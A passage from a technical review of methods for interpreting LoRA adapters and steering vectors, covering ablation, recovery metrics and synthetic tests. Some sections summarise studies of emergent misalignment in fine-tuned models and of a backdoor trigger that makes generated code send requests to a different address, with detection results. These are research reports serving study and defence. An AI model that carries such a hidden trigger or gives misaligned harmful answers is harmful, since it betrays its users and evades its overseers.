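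In a separate test, making all the singular values in each module equal, while keeping their sum fixed, improved performance on the target task for 16 of 18 adapters. An update with equal singular values has no unique components, so these adapters evidently didn't need components of distinct strengths. *Spectral Surgery* (2026) had mixed results when it used gradients to choose which singular values to raise or lower, also keeping their sum fixed. A Llama adapter's accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 0.740 to 0.784, but a Qwen adapter's instruction-following score fell from 0.590 to 0.173. In one of the settings tested, the Qwen adapter scored 0.598 after a random reweighting, although that may have changed the update less.

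### Different seeds give different updates

LoRA training normally starts with B at zero and A at random values. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, work out what this does to the first step of gradient descent. The update after that step is

ΔW = −c G A₀ᵀA₀,

where G is the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would follow, A₀ is the random starting matrix and c is a positive constant. The update's output directions come from G, which depends on the data. Its input directions lie in the span of A₀'s rows, which the random seed determines. If A changes little during training, we would expect two seeds to give similar output directions but unrelated input directions.

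*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports that, with the same training loss and two seeds, the updates had a cosine similarity between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. The strongest output directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.07 for the strongest input directions.

Two such adapters can still behave alike because real inputs do not fill the whole space. Suppose every input has the form (t, t). An adapter with A = (1, 0) and an adapter with A = (0, 1) both map this input to t, so with the same B they give identical outputs, although their updates are perpendicular. They would differ on an input such as (1, 0). *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) gives a real example. Adapters from 15 seeds had updates with a cosine of only 0.026, but their predictions correlated at 0.934 when they shared a final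 readout.

Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection*, found something similar in adapters for an image model that flags damaged regions of microscope slides. Two seeds gave false-positive rates of 1.57% and 1.17%, a small difference compared with the fall from about 10% when they changed how they selected the training images. They describe the two seeds' updates as nearly orthogonal, but this overstates the difference. The distance between the updates was 1.08 to 1.10 times their typical size. For two updates of equal size,

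distance² / size² = 2 − 2 × cosine,

so perpendicular updates would be 1.41 apart, and a distance of 1.1 implies a cosine of about 0.4.

Even with the seed held fixed, the distance between adapters predicted their behaviour poorly. Leaving images with marker ink out of the training set moved the adapters by 0.26 and left false positives unchanged, while changing the tissue-detection method moved them by 0.32 and removed most of the false positives. Comparing adapters by what they do on the same inputs is therefore safer. A researcher who finds an important input direction in one adapter should expect it to be absent from an equally good adapter trained with another seed.

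### Testing where an adapter writes

In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) argue that a few output directions carry most of what an adapter learns. They trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on several reasoning tasks, with 1,024 training examples, at most 256 test questions and two seeds. In four late layers, the adapters changed the query matrix (which helps determine how much attention each token receives), the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix.

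They trained an ordinary adapter for a while, then computed a matrix U whose perpendicular unit columns span the columns of B. With C = UᵀB, the update BA equals UCA exactly. They then froze U and continued training C and A, which confined the adapter's output to the span of U. This span is the same for B and BR for any invertible R, so it doesn't depend on how the update is factored, though the individual columns of U may. In 14 conversions, accuracy was the same immediately before and after.

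The most informative experiment split the B of a fully trained, unconstrained adapter into the part inside this learned basis, UUᵀB, and the part outside it, (I − UUᵀ)B, then tested each part with no further training. The table gives test accuracy, with each part's share of the adapter's energy in brackets.

| Task and model | No adapter | Full adapter | Inside learned basis | Outside learned basis | Inside random basis |
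|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen | 0.3242 | 0.6133 | 0.5312 (95.9%) | 0.2930 (4.1%) | 0.3125 (0.6%) |
| GSM8K, Llama | 0.4844 | 0.6191 | 0.6094 (95.2%) | 0.4707 (4.8%) | 0.4766 (0.3%) |
| MathQA, Qwen | 0.1094 | 0.5000 | 0.4746 (97.1%) | 0.1035 (2.9%) | 0.1309 (0.6%) |
| StrategyQA, Qwen | 0.5625 | 0.6582 | 0.6699 (97.6%) | 0.5625 (2.4%) | 0.5625 (0.5%) |

The part of the adapter inside the learned basis is sufficient for most of the improvement, and the part outside it is not sufficient for any. But the comparison with a random basis adds little. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average k/d of any update's energy, which is under 1% here. Keeping only that part deletes over 99% of the adapter, which should return the model to roughly its original accuracy whatever the deleted part contained. A fairer control would keep other directions from the adapter's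 output span that hold as much energy as the learned basis, but no such directions exist when the learned basis holds 96%. The test would be more informative with a smaller learned basis.

The results for GSM8K on Qwen also don fully match Sato and colleagues' summary that projection preserves almost all of the full adapter's performance. The part inside the basis kept 72% of the improvement. Removing the part outside it, which held the other 4.1% of the energy, therefore eliminated more than a quarter of the improvement, even though that part had no benefit by itself. The part outside the basis seems to contribute to the behaviour without being sufficient for it.

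(The energy shares have a problem of their own. The wording suggests that they are shares of B rather than of ΔW. If so, they would change with the choice of factors, although the projected model would not.)

### What continued training can show

Sato and colleagues also converted a partly trained adapter to different bases and then continued training. On GSM8K with Qwen, the adapter scored 0.5703 in the learned basis and 0.3223 in a random basis. They conclude that the same trained state develops differently depending on where it can write. But the adapters did not effectively start from the same state. An update confined to a random basis can't represent B, so converting to that basis must have discarded nearly everything the adapter had learned.

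They then kept only the top two, four or eight learned directions in each matrix and continued training. Keeping two or four always did at least as well as keeping eight. On GSM8K with Qwen, accuracy was 0.5547 with two directions, 0.5488 with four and 0.5352 with eight. These differences are smaller than the standard error, which is about 3 percentage points for an accuracy near 50% on 256 questions. Averaging two seeds on the same questions doesn't remove that error.

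More importantly, further training can rebuild what the truncation removed, so the result shows that two directions per matrix are enough for training to reach this accuracy. Finding out whether the adapter was already using only those two would require testing it straight after the truncation. Another result from the same paper shows that training can use a subspace that an already trained adapter had not used. On MathQA with Llama, the part of a trained adapter in a subspace spanned by principal components of the original model's activations scored only 0.3867. An adapter trained in such a subspace from the start scored 0.4648, close to the full adapter's 0.4707.

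The basis also depends on when it was frozen. After 100 steps on Qwen, the conversion was exact, but 300 more steps of training inside that basis lowered accuracy from 0.3711 to 0.3145. Freezing after 300 steps and training for 100 more gave an accuracy of 0.5313. The output span that matters for the finished adapter was apparently still forming at step 100.

### Removing single directions

Sato and colleagues removed learned directions one at a time and measured accuracy on GSM8K. On Qwen, the most damaging removal lowered accuracy by 0.1426, half of the adapter's improvement, which is good evidence that one direction contributes a great deal. The largest drop on Llama was 0.0078, or two questions out of 256, although about 16 answers changed. This is not evidence that any single Llama direction contributes much, but one still could if other directions compensate when it is removed.

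The Qwen direction lies in a query matrix, so the adapter uses it to change the attention pattern and does not write it directly into the residual stream. Sato and colleagues also emphasise that the strongest effects cluster in late query, attention output and feed-forward matrices, but only those matrices had adapters, so the effects could not have appeared anywhere else.

In all six combinations of three tasks and two models, the strongest direction was the first column of U in its matrix. If the columns are ordered from largest to smallest, these ablations may simply have removed the largest part of the write matrix. The paper does not report how much energy each ablation removed, so we can't tell whether these directions matter more than their size would suggest. The reported effects were also selected as the largest of many measured on test accuracy, which will have exaggerated them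 somewhat.

Keeping the 32 highest-ranked directions across the whole adapter gave 0.5527 on GSM8K with Qwen, compared with 0.3203 for 32 random ones. This supports the claim that some directions matter more than others, though the two sets are matched in number but not necessarily in energy. Controls with rotated axes gave mixed results, so the evidence is stronger for the span of the directions than for the individual axes, and Sato and colleagues do not claim that the individual columns of U are special.

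### Removing whole modules

A rank-one adapter has only one component per matrix, so there are no axes to rotate. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning transcripts. It adapts seven matrices in each of 64 layers, which gives 192 feed-forward components and 256 attention components. On three benchmarks, it achieved 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

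Ward and colleagues removed each component in turn and measured the KL divergence from the intact adapter's predictions. Components in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects, and feed-forward components had larger effects than attention components. KL divergence reflects any change in the output, including changes unrelated to reasoning, so they also removed all the components of each type and measured benchmark accuracy.

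| Benchmark | No adapter | Full adapter | Attention part removed | Feed-forward part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.2333 | 0.5000 | 0.3667 | 0.1333 |
| MATH500 | 0.8340 | 0.9100 | 0.9000 | 0.8440 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.4899 | 0.5808 | 0.5152 | 0.5051 |

On MATH500, removing the attention part loses 13% of the improvement and removing the feed-forward part loses 87%, which add up to 100%. On GPQA-Diamond, the losses are 72% and 83%. These add up to 155%, so we can't treat them as shares, and each part seems to need the other. The two ablated models also differ by only two of 198 questions on GPQA-Diamond, so the claim that feed-forward components matter more rests mainly on MATH500 and on AIME, which has just 30 problems. Removing random groups of components with the same functional energy would be a useful control.

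An adapter's effect can also appear in parts of the model that contain none of its weights. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) adapted only the query, key and value matrices of attention in Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they intervened on the outputs of whole blocks, feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total effect. The adapted attention changes the input to later feed-forward blocks, which pass the effect on.

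But ablating a block may also remove the block's original function, so the 58.4% is not a share of the adapter's effect. In a better-designed follow-up, they replaced a block's output with its output from a run without the adapter, and the feed-forward blocks again carried part of the effect. To compare parts of the adapter, they also removed its update to one matrix type at a time. The value matrices, which determine the content that attention moves, accounted for about 46% of the measured attention effect, and the query and key matrices for about 27% each.

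### Intruder dimensions

The part of an adapter that carries its intended behaviour may differ from the part that causes its side effects. Shuttleworth and colleagues studied forgetting, which is the loss of general language ability during fine-tuning. They computed the singular vectors of the whole fine-tuned matrix W₀ + ΔW and compared them with those of the original matrix W₀. They call a new singular vector y an intruder dimension if its cosine with every original singular vector xᵢ is below a threshold ε:

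maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε.

In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA adapters up to rank 256 produced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest singular vectors of a matrix, but full fine-tuning almost never did.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they rescaled the strongest one in each matrix, with singular value σ and directions u and v, by a factor λ:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

With λ = 0.7, a rank-8 adapter for detecting duplicate questions lost no accuracy, and the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by 33.2%. For a rank-256 mathematics adapter, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 33.3% and accuracy by 0.1%. The trade-off was less favourable in other cases, such as a rank-16 mathematics adapter for which λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by 46.5% but also reduced accuracy by 15.0%. The intruders in that adapter therefore also contributed to its accuracy.

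As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank a neighbouring singular vector from the original model, with a similar singular value. Forgetting rose and accuracy fell, so shrinking a component of that size does not always reduce forgetting. But we expect shrinking part of the original model to damage general ability. Shrinking the whole adapter would be a more relevant comparison, because it should also reduce forgetting and may lower accuracy only slightly. They do not report that comparison.

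*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) comes closer because its interventions are matched on size. It predicts the update strength at which an intruder should appear in each layer, and finds that layers with updates above this strength accounted for up to 240 times more forgetting than layers below it. Together, the two studies are good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting.

Intruders, however, are components of the sum of the original matrix W₀ and the adapter's update ΔW, not of ΔW alone. For example, if W₀ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and ΔW has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), their sum has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Removing the sum's strongest singular component leaves rows of about (0.11, −0.17) and (−0.17, 0.28), which differ from those of W₀ because the removed component combined parts of both matrices. For the same reason, removing the intruders from a model with a rank-one adapter doesn't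 restore the original model. An experiment meant to isolate the adapter's contribution should therefore edit ΔW.

### A protocol for one adapter

Suppose an adapter improves a model's score on some task, and a researcher suspects that one output direction u of one adapted matrix carries the improvement. These steps would test that without any retraining:

1. Divide the data into three parts. Use one to find u, one to choose the layer and any other settings, and one only for the final measurements. Score the model with and without the adapter to find the total improvement.
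2. Replace ΔW with (I − uuᵀ)ΔW. Record the share of the improvement that disappears, and the share p of the update's functional energy that u held.
3. Restore u and delete other perpendicular output directions whose combined functional energy is also about p. If u holds more than half the energy, this is impossible. Multiplying the whole update by √(1 − p) leaves the right amount of energy, but is a weaker control because it changes ΔW less.
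4. Choose another direction w in the adapter's output span, perpendicular to u. Remove (u + w)/√2 and (u − w)/√2 separately, then remove u and w together. If the rotated removals do as much damage as removing u, the evidence favours the span and not u itself.
5. Keep only uuᵀΔW, and compare it with √p × ΔW, which has the same functional energy.

In the example from the start of this section, ΔW has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), so it turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, x₂). Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, each has a mean square of 1, and the behaviour depends only on the second output. The suspected direction, u = (0, 1), then holds 20% of the functional energy.

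| Edit to ΔW | Energy left | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | x₂ |
| Remove u | 80% | 0 |
| Shrink the whole update | 80% | 0.89x₂ |
| Remove (1, 1)/√2 | 50% | 0.5x₂ − x₁ |
| Keep only u | 20% | x₂ |
| Shrink the whole update | 20% | 0.45x₂ |

Removing u eliminates the behaviour, while shrinking the whole update to the energy left after that removal reduces the behaviour by only 11%. Keeping u alone preserves the behaviour completely. Removing the rotated direction takes out more energy than removing u, but leaves half the response to x₂ and adds an unwanted response to x₁. These results would support the claim that the behaviour depends on u rather than on the update's overall strength or the rotated direction.

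Results from a real adapter will rarely be this clear. If removing u changes little, the researcher should check for redundancy by also removing the corresponding directions from the other adapted matrices. If removing u has a large effect, the researcher should include questions with different wording and subject matter in the final measurements, and compare the results question by question across conditions. The researcher should then train a second adapter with another seed and look for u among its output directions. If the second adapter performs equally well without u, then u may still explain how the original adapter works, but the task does not require it.

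## If steering reproduces an adapter's effect, is that what the adapter does?

Deleting parts of ΔW tests what an adapter loses without them. Researchers also steer the original model, without the adapter, to see whether this reproduces the adapter's effect.

Cao, Lou and colleagues describe a common design in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They run both models on identical prompts and average the difference between their activations at each chosen layer:

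v = mean of (h_adapted − h_original).

They then add αv to the original model's activations. To measure how much of the adapter's effect returns, one can compute

recovery = (steered score − original score) / (adapted score − original score).

High recovery is easily mistaken for an explanation of the adapter. There are three conclusions one might draw from it:

- The shift can produce the effect. Adding v to the original model changes its behaviour as the adapter does.
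- The adapter produces this shift. It moves activations along v by about this much on the inputs where the effect appears.
- The adapter's effect passes through the shift. If we take away only this part of what the adapter does, the effect disappears.

Recovery alone supports only the first claim. If v is the mean difference and α is 1, the second claim is true on average by construction, but it may be false for a particular input. Testing the third requires a removal experiment, because a redundant adapter could keep its effect after losing the part of its output along v.

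### Robot policies

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements by refining noise over a few steps. Small "timestep modules" give each layer three vectors (a scale, a shift and a gate) that indicate the current step. In the steered model, these vectors depend only on the step, so the change that reinforcement learning (RL) makes to the shift at a given step is the same for every image and instruction and doesn't need to be averaged.

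Oh and colleagues added this change to the original policy at every layer and step, and tested four strengths. A strength of 1 is the size of the change that RL made.

| Benchmark | Success before RL | Success after RL | Recovery at strength 1 | Best recovery (strength) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 82.8% | 93.6% | 15% | 50.0% (0.5) |
| LIBERO Object | 95.4% | 99.2% | 58% | 89.5% (2) |
| LIBERO Spatial | 85.0% | 96.6% | 60% | 60.3% (1) |
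| ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 28% | 46.1% (2) |
| MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 63% | 62.9% (1) |

The best recoveries are somewhat optimistic because Oh and colleagues chose the best strength for each benchmark using the same success rates they report, and they describe no separate data for the choice. The 89.5% recovery is also less impressive than it looks, since RL raised success on that benchmark by only 3.8 points.

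The strength 1 column is more relevant to what RL did, because at strength 2 the policy receives twice the shift that RL produced. A better result at strength 2 shows that the direction is useful, but not that RL worked this way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a similar check in language models, with steering at the size of the natural change in activations.

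A separate experiment helps explain the part of the gain that steering did not recover. Oh and colleagues reset everything in the RL-trained policy except the timestep modules to its original weights, and this kept 97% of the gain on ManiSkill. Resetting only the timestep modules kept 15%, so they are close to necessary for the gain on that benchmark. Steering with the shift alone at strength 1 recovered 28%, so most of the ManiSkill gain must depend on the scale and gate vectors, or on their combination with the shift.

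In another robot model, GR00T N1.5, keeping only the trained timestep modules preserved 19% of the gain and keeping only the other trained weights preserved 10%. The two changes evidently work together, and we couldn't divide the gain between them. (Most of these policies came from RL on the full set of weights rather than from adapters, but the same reasoning applies to an adapter.)

### A successful vector that is not the adapter's shift

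Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of one of the first two conclusions holding without the other in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They studied eight image and video generators improved by RL, six of them with LoRA adapters. For each generator, they compared two sets of constant vectors, adding each set to the original model's layers identically for every prompt and token. One set was the average activation difference. They trained the other so that the steered model's predictions matched those of the RL-trained model.

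The average shifts recovered 12% to 79% of the gain in reward, and the trained vectors recovered 90% to 112%. For a model trained to render requested text in images, the average recovered 21.5% and the trained vectors 94.4%. Training had started from the average, and in a shorter run the vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it. Yet when Meral and colleagues kept only the part of the trained vectors perpendicular to the average, it retained 96% of their effect. So for this adapter, a component absent from the average shift is enough to produce nearly all of the gain. A run that started from zero reached nearly the same gain as the shorter run, but its vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with the shorter run's, so at most one of the two sets could be the shift that the adapter itself produces.

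The trained vectors imitate the adapters closely. An adapter trained on human preferences also made images less colourful and less varied, reducing a measure of colour to 0.550 of its original value and a measure of variety among images from the same prompt to 0.517. Steering reduced them to 0.542 and 0.522, although the vectors were not trained on either measure.

Constant vectors can also partly imitate an arbitrary weight change. Meral and colleagues replaced each adapter's output factor with random numbers and trained vectors to match the resulting model. The vectors removed 44.0% and 32.6% of the prediction error for two random updates, compared with 86.5% and 68.8% for the real ones. This is good evidence that RL's changes are unusually easy to reproduce with constant vectors, but it does not show that the adapters themselves add those vectors.

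Cao and colleagues steered a model with three times the average activation difference between it and a version fine-tuned on insecure code. The steered model gave harmful answers more often overall than the fine-tuned model, with less stray code in them, and it answered some requests that the fine-tuned model refused. Recovering more than 100% of an adapter's effect can therefore be a sign that steering is doing something different from the adapter.

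### Adapters that write along one line

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* comes closer to the second conclusion, because it measures what the adapter itself adds. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks that lead to surprising generalisation. In one, the model learns to choose risky options that are not labelled as risky, and can then describe itself as risk-seeking.

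They trained a rank-64 LoRA on one feed-forward matrix and recorded its output at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosine between almost any two of these outputs had an absolute value close to 1, so the adapter writes along one line. The sign and length of its output may still vary from token to token, because the absolute value of the cosine doesn't measure either.

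The researchers tested whether a constant vector could replace the adapter. They extracted a vector from these outputs, scaled it to the adapter's average strength and added it to the original model. On a task where the model has to infer an unnamed function such as 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. The paper describes the adapter as essentially adding a constant vector, but it has stronger evidence for a single direction than for a constant strength.

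Steering vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where neither generalised. For tasks about unnamed functions and cities, however, the researchers added these vectors only at the code name's tokens, so the intervention depended on the input. Different seeds also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

The paper never removes the shared direction from the adapter's output, so we don't know whether the small part of the output outside that direction matters. It might, since Sato and colleagues' Qwen adapter lost more than a quarter of its improvement when it lost 4.1% of its energy.

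### Ablating one model's direction in another

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, also gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction from one misaligned model's activations and ablated it in others. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models trained on other data and in other ways. This is strong evidence that the direction is not an artifact of one training run, though Soligo and colleagues cautioned that it does not rule out a more complex representation.

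Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the agreement between directions depends on the training data. Soligo and colleagues had reported cosines mostly above 0.8 between directions from different models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, Li and colleagues got an average cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical data as code without changing its content lowered the cosine with the original medical direction to 0.46.

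Li and colleagues also ablated directions in the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Its misalignment rate fell from 4.48% to 1.30% when they ablated its own direction, but rose to 15.28% when they ablated the direction from the insecure-code model. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the second ablation left the medical direction almost unchanged. It is less clear why misalignment rose. The experiment had no random direction for comparison, so the rise could be a general effect of disturbing the model's activations. It also covered only one pair of datasets at one layer. The result counts against a single direction shared by all such models, but not against a direction transferring between models trained on similar datasets.

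Other evidence on what these models share is mixed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) inserts the outputs of fine-tuned attention heads into the original model's computation and finds that three of the five highest-ranked head locations recur in every fine-tuned model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment.

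Even if the ablation transferred perfectly, it would not settle the third conclusion, because ablating a direction in an adapted model removes the original model's activity along that direction as well as whatever the adapter added.

### Removing only what the adapter adds

The decisive comparison removes the adapter's contribution along u and keeps the original model's. One way is to replace ΔW with (I − uuᵀ)ΔW, as in the protocol for a single adapter. Another is to run the original model on the same tokens and reset the adapted model's reading to the original's:

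h' = h_adapted − ((h_adapted − h_original)·u)u.

Resetting a direction to its value in the original model can give a different result from ablating it when a behaviour needs something that the original model already supplies. Suppose the behaviour requires readings above 1 along both u and w. The original model has 2 along u and 0 along w, and the adapter adds 3 along w only. Ablating u eliminates the behaviour, but the adapter never altered u, so it would be wrong to conclude that the adapter works through u. Resetting u to its original value changes nothing, while resetting w eliminates the behaviour and correctly identifies the adapter's contribution.

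Editing the matrix and resetting the activation can also give different results. The edit removes only what the adapter writes directly, while a reset at a later layer also removes changes the original model's layers made in response to the adapter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a cosine of 0.04 between Soligo and colleagues' misalignment direction and the output of a rank-one adapter. Removing the direction from such an adapter would delete 0.04², or 0.16%, of its squared norm, and would probably do almost nothing. Yet ablating the direction in the activations removes most of the misalignment. A plausible explanation is that later layers convert the adapter's output into the misalignment direction, and a reset at those layers would test this.

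Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the reset in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They fine-tuned three small models on documents containing false facts, and took u from the average activation difference on unrelated text. Resetting u at the middle layer made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests the shift is partly overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, even resetting unrelated directions did noticeable damage, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

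For comparison, they reset directions given by the difference between two random activations of the original model, which had little effect in the other two models. This control is weaker than it looks because a reset changes an activation only as far as the two models differ along the chosen direction, and they differ consistently along u. A stricter control would use a direction perpendicular to u along which fine-tuning changed the activations equally strongly. They measured prediction loss, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the models' answers about the false facts depend on u.

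Meral and colleagues ran a related test on a route instead of a direction. In their image models, image tokens get information from text tokens through attention. When they replaced this information with the original model's values, the adapter for rendering text kept 26.4% of its gain and the steering vectors kept 20.5%, so most of both effects passes through this route. When they gave the adapted model values from the steered model instead, it kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with only 44.0% for values from a model steered towards human preferences. This is much better evidence that steering and the adapter work alike than a high recovery score, though both could still send more than one constant vector along the route.

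### Why one vector may not be enough

A steering vector is the same for every input, but an adapter's output ΔWx depends on x. If m is the average output, then

mean of ‖ΔWx‖² = ‖m‖² + mean of ‖ΔWx − m‖².

Steering with m reproduces only the first term. Suppose a rank-one adapter adds 3u to half the inputs and −3u to the other half. Then m is zero, so steering with it does nothing, even though removing u from the adapter's output would eliminate its whole effect. Low recovery therefore does not show that a direction is unimportant. An adapter of higher rank can write along different directions for different inputs, in which case no single direction can capture its output, even if the steering strength varies by input.

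Meral and colleagues measured the constant part by averaging the LoRA's output at each layer. Adding these averages to the original model closed 62.5% of the gap in predictions for the human-preference adapter but only 30.8% for the text-rendering one, while adding the full output closed all of it. Constant vectors also reproduced only part of the effect of adapters that taught a model to draw new people or objects by supervised training. For six fictional people, trained constant vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement, less than a LoRA with the same number of parameters.

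Steering approximates fine-tuning better when the added vector depends on the activation, but the methods still aren't equivalent. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that steering after a block acts on the sum of the block's input and its computed output, so it can't treat them differently. Fine-tuning inside the block changes only the computed output.

An adapter's effect on behaviour can depend on the input even if its output does not, because later layers can respond differently to the same added vector. In the out-of-context reasoning experiments, one constant vector made Gemma choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise, with almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the training task. To find out whether an adapter shifts activations differently on different inputs, a researcher has to compare its outputs across those inputs. The choice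 of inputs also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found moderate to high overlap between the shifts on training and evaluation prompts, so the average shift on one set may be only a rough guide to the other.

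## What does a test on synthetic weight updates establish?

Nobody knows which directions an ordinary adapter uses, so when a method identifies one, researchers can't check whether it is correct. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives this lack of ground truth as the reason interpretability results are hard to evaluate. Researchers get around this problem by building networks or weight updates whose content they know in advance, then counting how often a method finds that content.

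Such tests began with whole transformers. *Tracr* (2023) turns short, readable programs into transformer weights, so the program is the correct explanation of the network. *InterpBench* (2024) contains 85 small transformers trained to do the same computations in the same components as compiled ones, plus one trained to follow a simplified version of GPT-2's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Training only the intended components to do their assigned computations did not ensure that the network matched the explanation, because other components still had sizeable effects on the output. The benchmark therefore also trains those components to have little effect.

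### Written updates and purpose-trained adapters

To make a written update, a researcher computes the entries of ΔW directly, for example by adding 10uvᵀ to a matrix for some chosen u and v. The researcher then knows every number in the update but may not know how it affects the model.

In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote eight hidden units into one layer of a version of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Together the units encoded a rule for converting compass directions into "ahead", "behind", "left" and "right", depending on which way an observer faces. For observers not facing north, the model's accuracy in predicting statements of this rule rose from 0.267 to 0.653. But the model made little use of the rule. Its correct answers on a task that needs the rule rose only from 7 to 10 out of 32, and on another spatial task they fell from 17 to 13 out of 40.

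A researcher who trains an adapter to produce a chosen behaviour knows what the behaviour is but not how the adapter produces it internally. Yang and colleagues trained one adapter on solutions in which they had shifted every conclusion to a fixed wrong label. It gave the shifted label on 128 of 128 questions in one test and 197 of 200 in the other, so it had almost certainly learned to output that label. The training data did not determine which layers or directions would produce that output.

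Even the description of the behaviour can be wrong. Yang and colleagues trained two further adapters on data that left out four of the sixteen combinations of heading and answer, and accuracy on those combinations was only 50% and 33%. An adapter would correctly write that right is south for an observer facing east, then answer that south is "behind", which is correct for an observer facing north. A researcher who recorded this adapter's content as "converts map directions to the observer's point of view" would be scoring methods against an incorrect description.

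### What success and failure mean

A method that finds the content planted in a synthetic weight update can recover content of that kind and strength from updates made the same way. Failure to find it shows a limit of the method.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model to write code that sends web requests to a different address when the prompt contains a secret phrase. A script listed the words that the weight change affected most, and a language model judged from the list whether anything was wrong. This method flagged 40 of 47 models in which fine-tuning had changed the weights of every layer, but none of 48 LoRA adapters. The adapters did contain the redirect, since the same judge flagged 41 of them when it saw how they changed the model's predictions on six example tasks. The method probably failed on the adapters because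 half of the list describes the last feed-forward block, which these adapters left unchanged.

Neither success nor failure says how often ordinary updates contain such content. Let s be the detection rate on updates with planted content, f the false-alarm rate on clean ones, and π the proportion of updates in use that contain the content. The share of detections that are correct is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

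Bulut's method had s = 0.85 and f = 0.022, from 7 false alarms in 320 clean updates. With these rates, 81% of detections would be correct if one update in ten had such a backdoor, but only 4% if one in a thousand did. The experiment measures s and f but cannot measure π, because the researcher chose how many updates to put a backdoor in. Also, s applies only to content like that in the test. When the hidden change altered a single character of the address, the method found it in none of 12 updates.

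### A planted direction that is too easy to find

Some tests are so easy that a method can't fail them. Suppose a researcher writes ΔW = 10uvᵀ + N, where N is noise with no singular value above 2, and asks whether the top singular component recovers u. Let û and v̂ be the top output and input directions of ΔW, and σ̂ its top singular value. The noise can lower the planted strength by at most 2, so σ̂ is at least 8. Multiplying by I − uuᵀ deletes the planted term, which gives

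σ̂(I − uuᵀ)û = (I − uuᵀ)ΔWv̂ = (I − uuᵀ)Nv̂.

The right-hand side has length at most 2, so the part of û perpendicular to u has length at most 2/8 = 0.25. The absolute cosine between û and u is therefore at least √(1 − 0.25²) ≈ 0.97. The method finds the planted direction in every such update, so running the test on a thousand of them would only confirm the algebra.

Now suppose the researcher applies the same method to a trained adapter with singular values 3, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6. It still returns a top direction, but that direction holds only

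9 / (9 + 7.84 + 7.29 + 6.76) = 29%

of the squared norm, barely more than the 25% it would hold if all four were equal. With singular values this close, a small change in the update could also give a very different top direction. The perfect score on the written update gives no reason to trust this direction, because the written update never posed the problem of choosing between components of similar strength.

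In *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) propose testing two consecutive components as a block when the second singular value is less than 10% below the first. The test could use, for example, the sum of their squared singular values. All four components here would form one block, so the researcher could make a claim about the four-dimensional subspace but not about its leading direction.

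Their simulations also show that detection depends heavily on the strength of the planted component, so a study that plants only strong components can make a method look perfect. They added a single component to 128 × 128 matrices of independent normal noise, whose largest singular value is about 22.6, and set the detection threshold so that 5% of pure noise matrices would exceed it. They detected components of strength 30 and 18 essentially every time, but detected one of strength 12 only 31% of the time and one of strength 8.5 only 9%.

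### Two different updates for one skill

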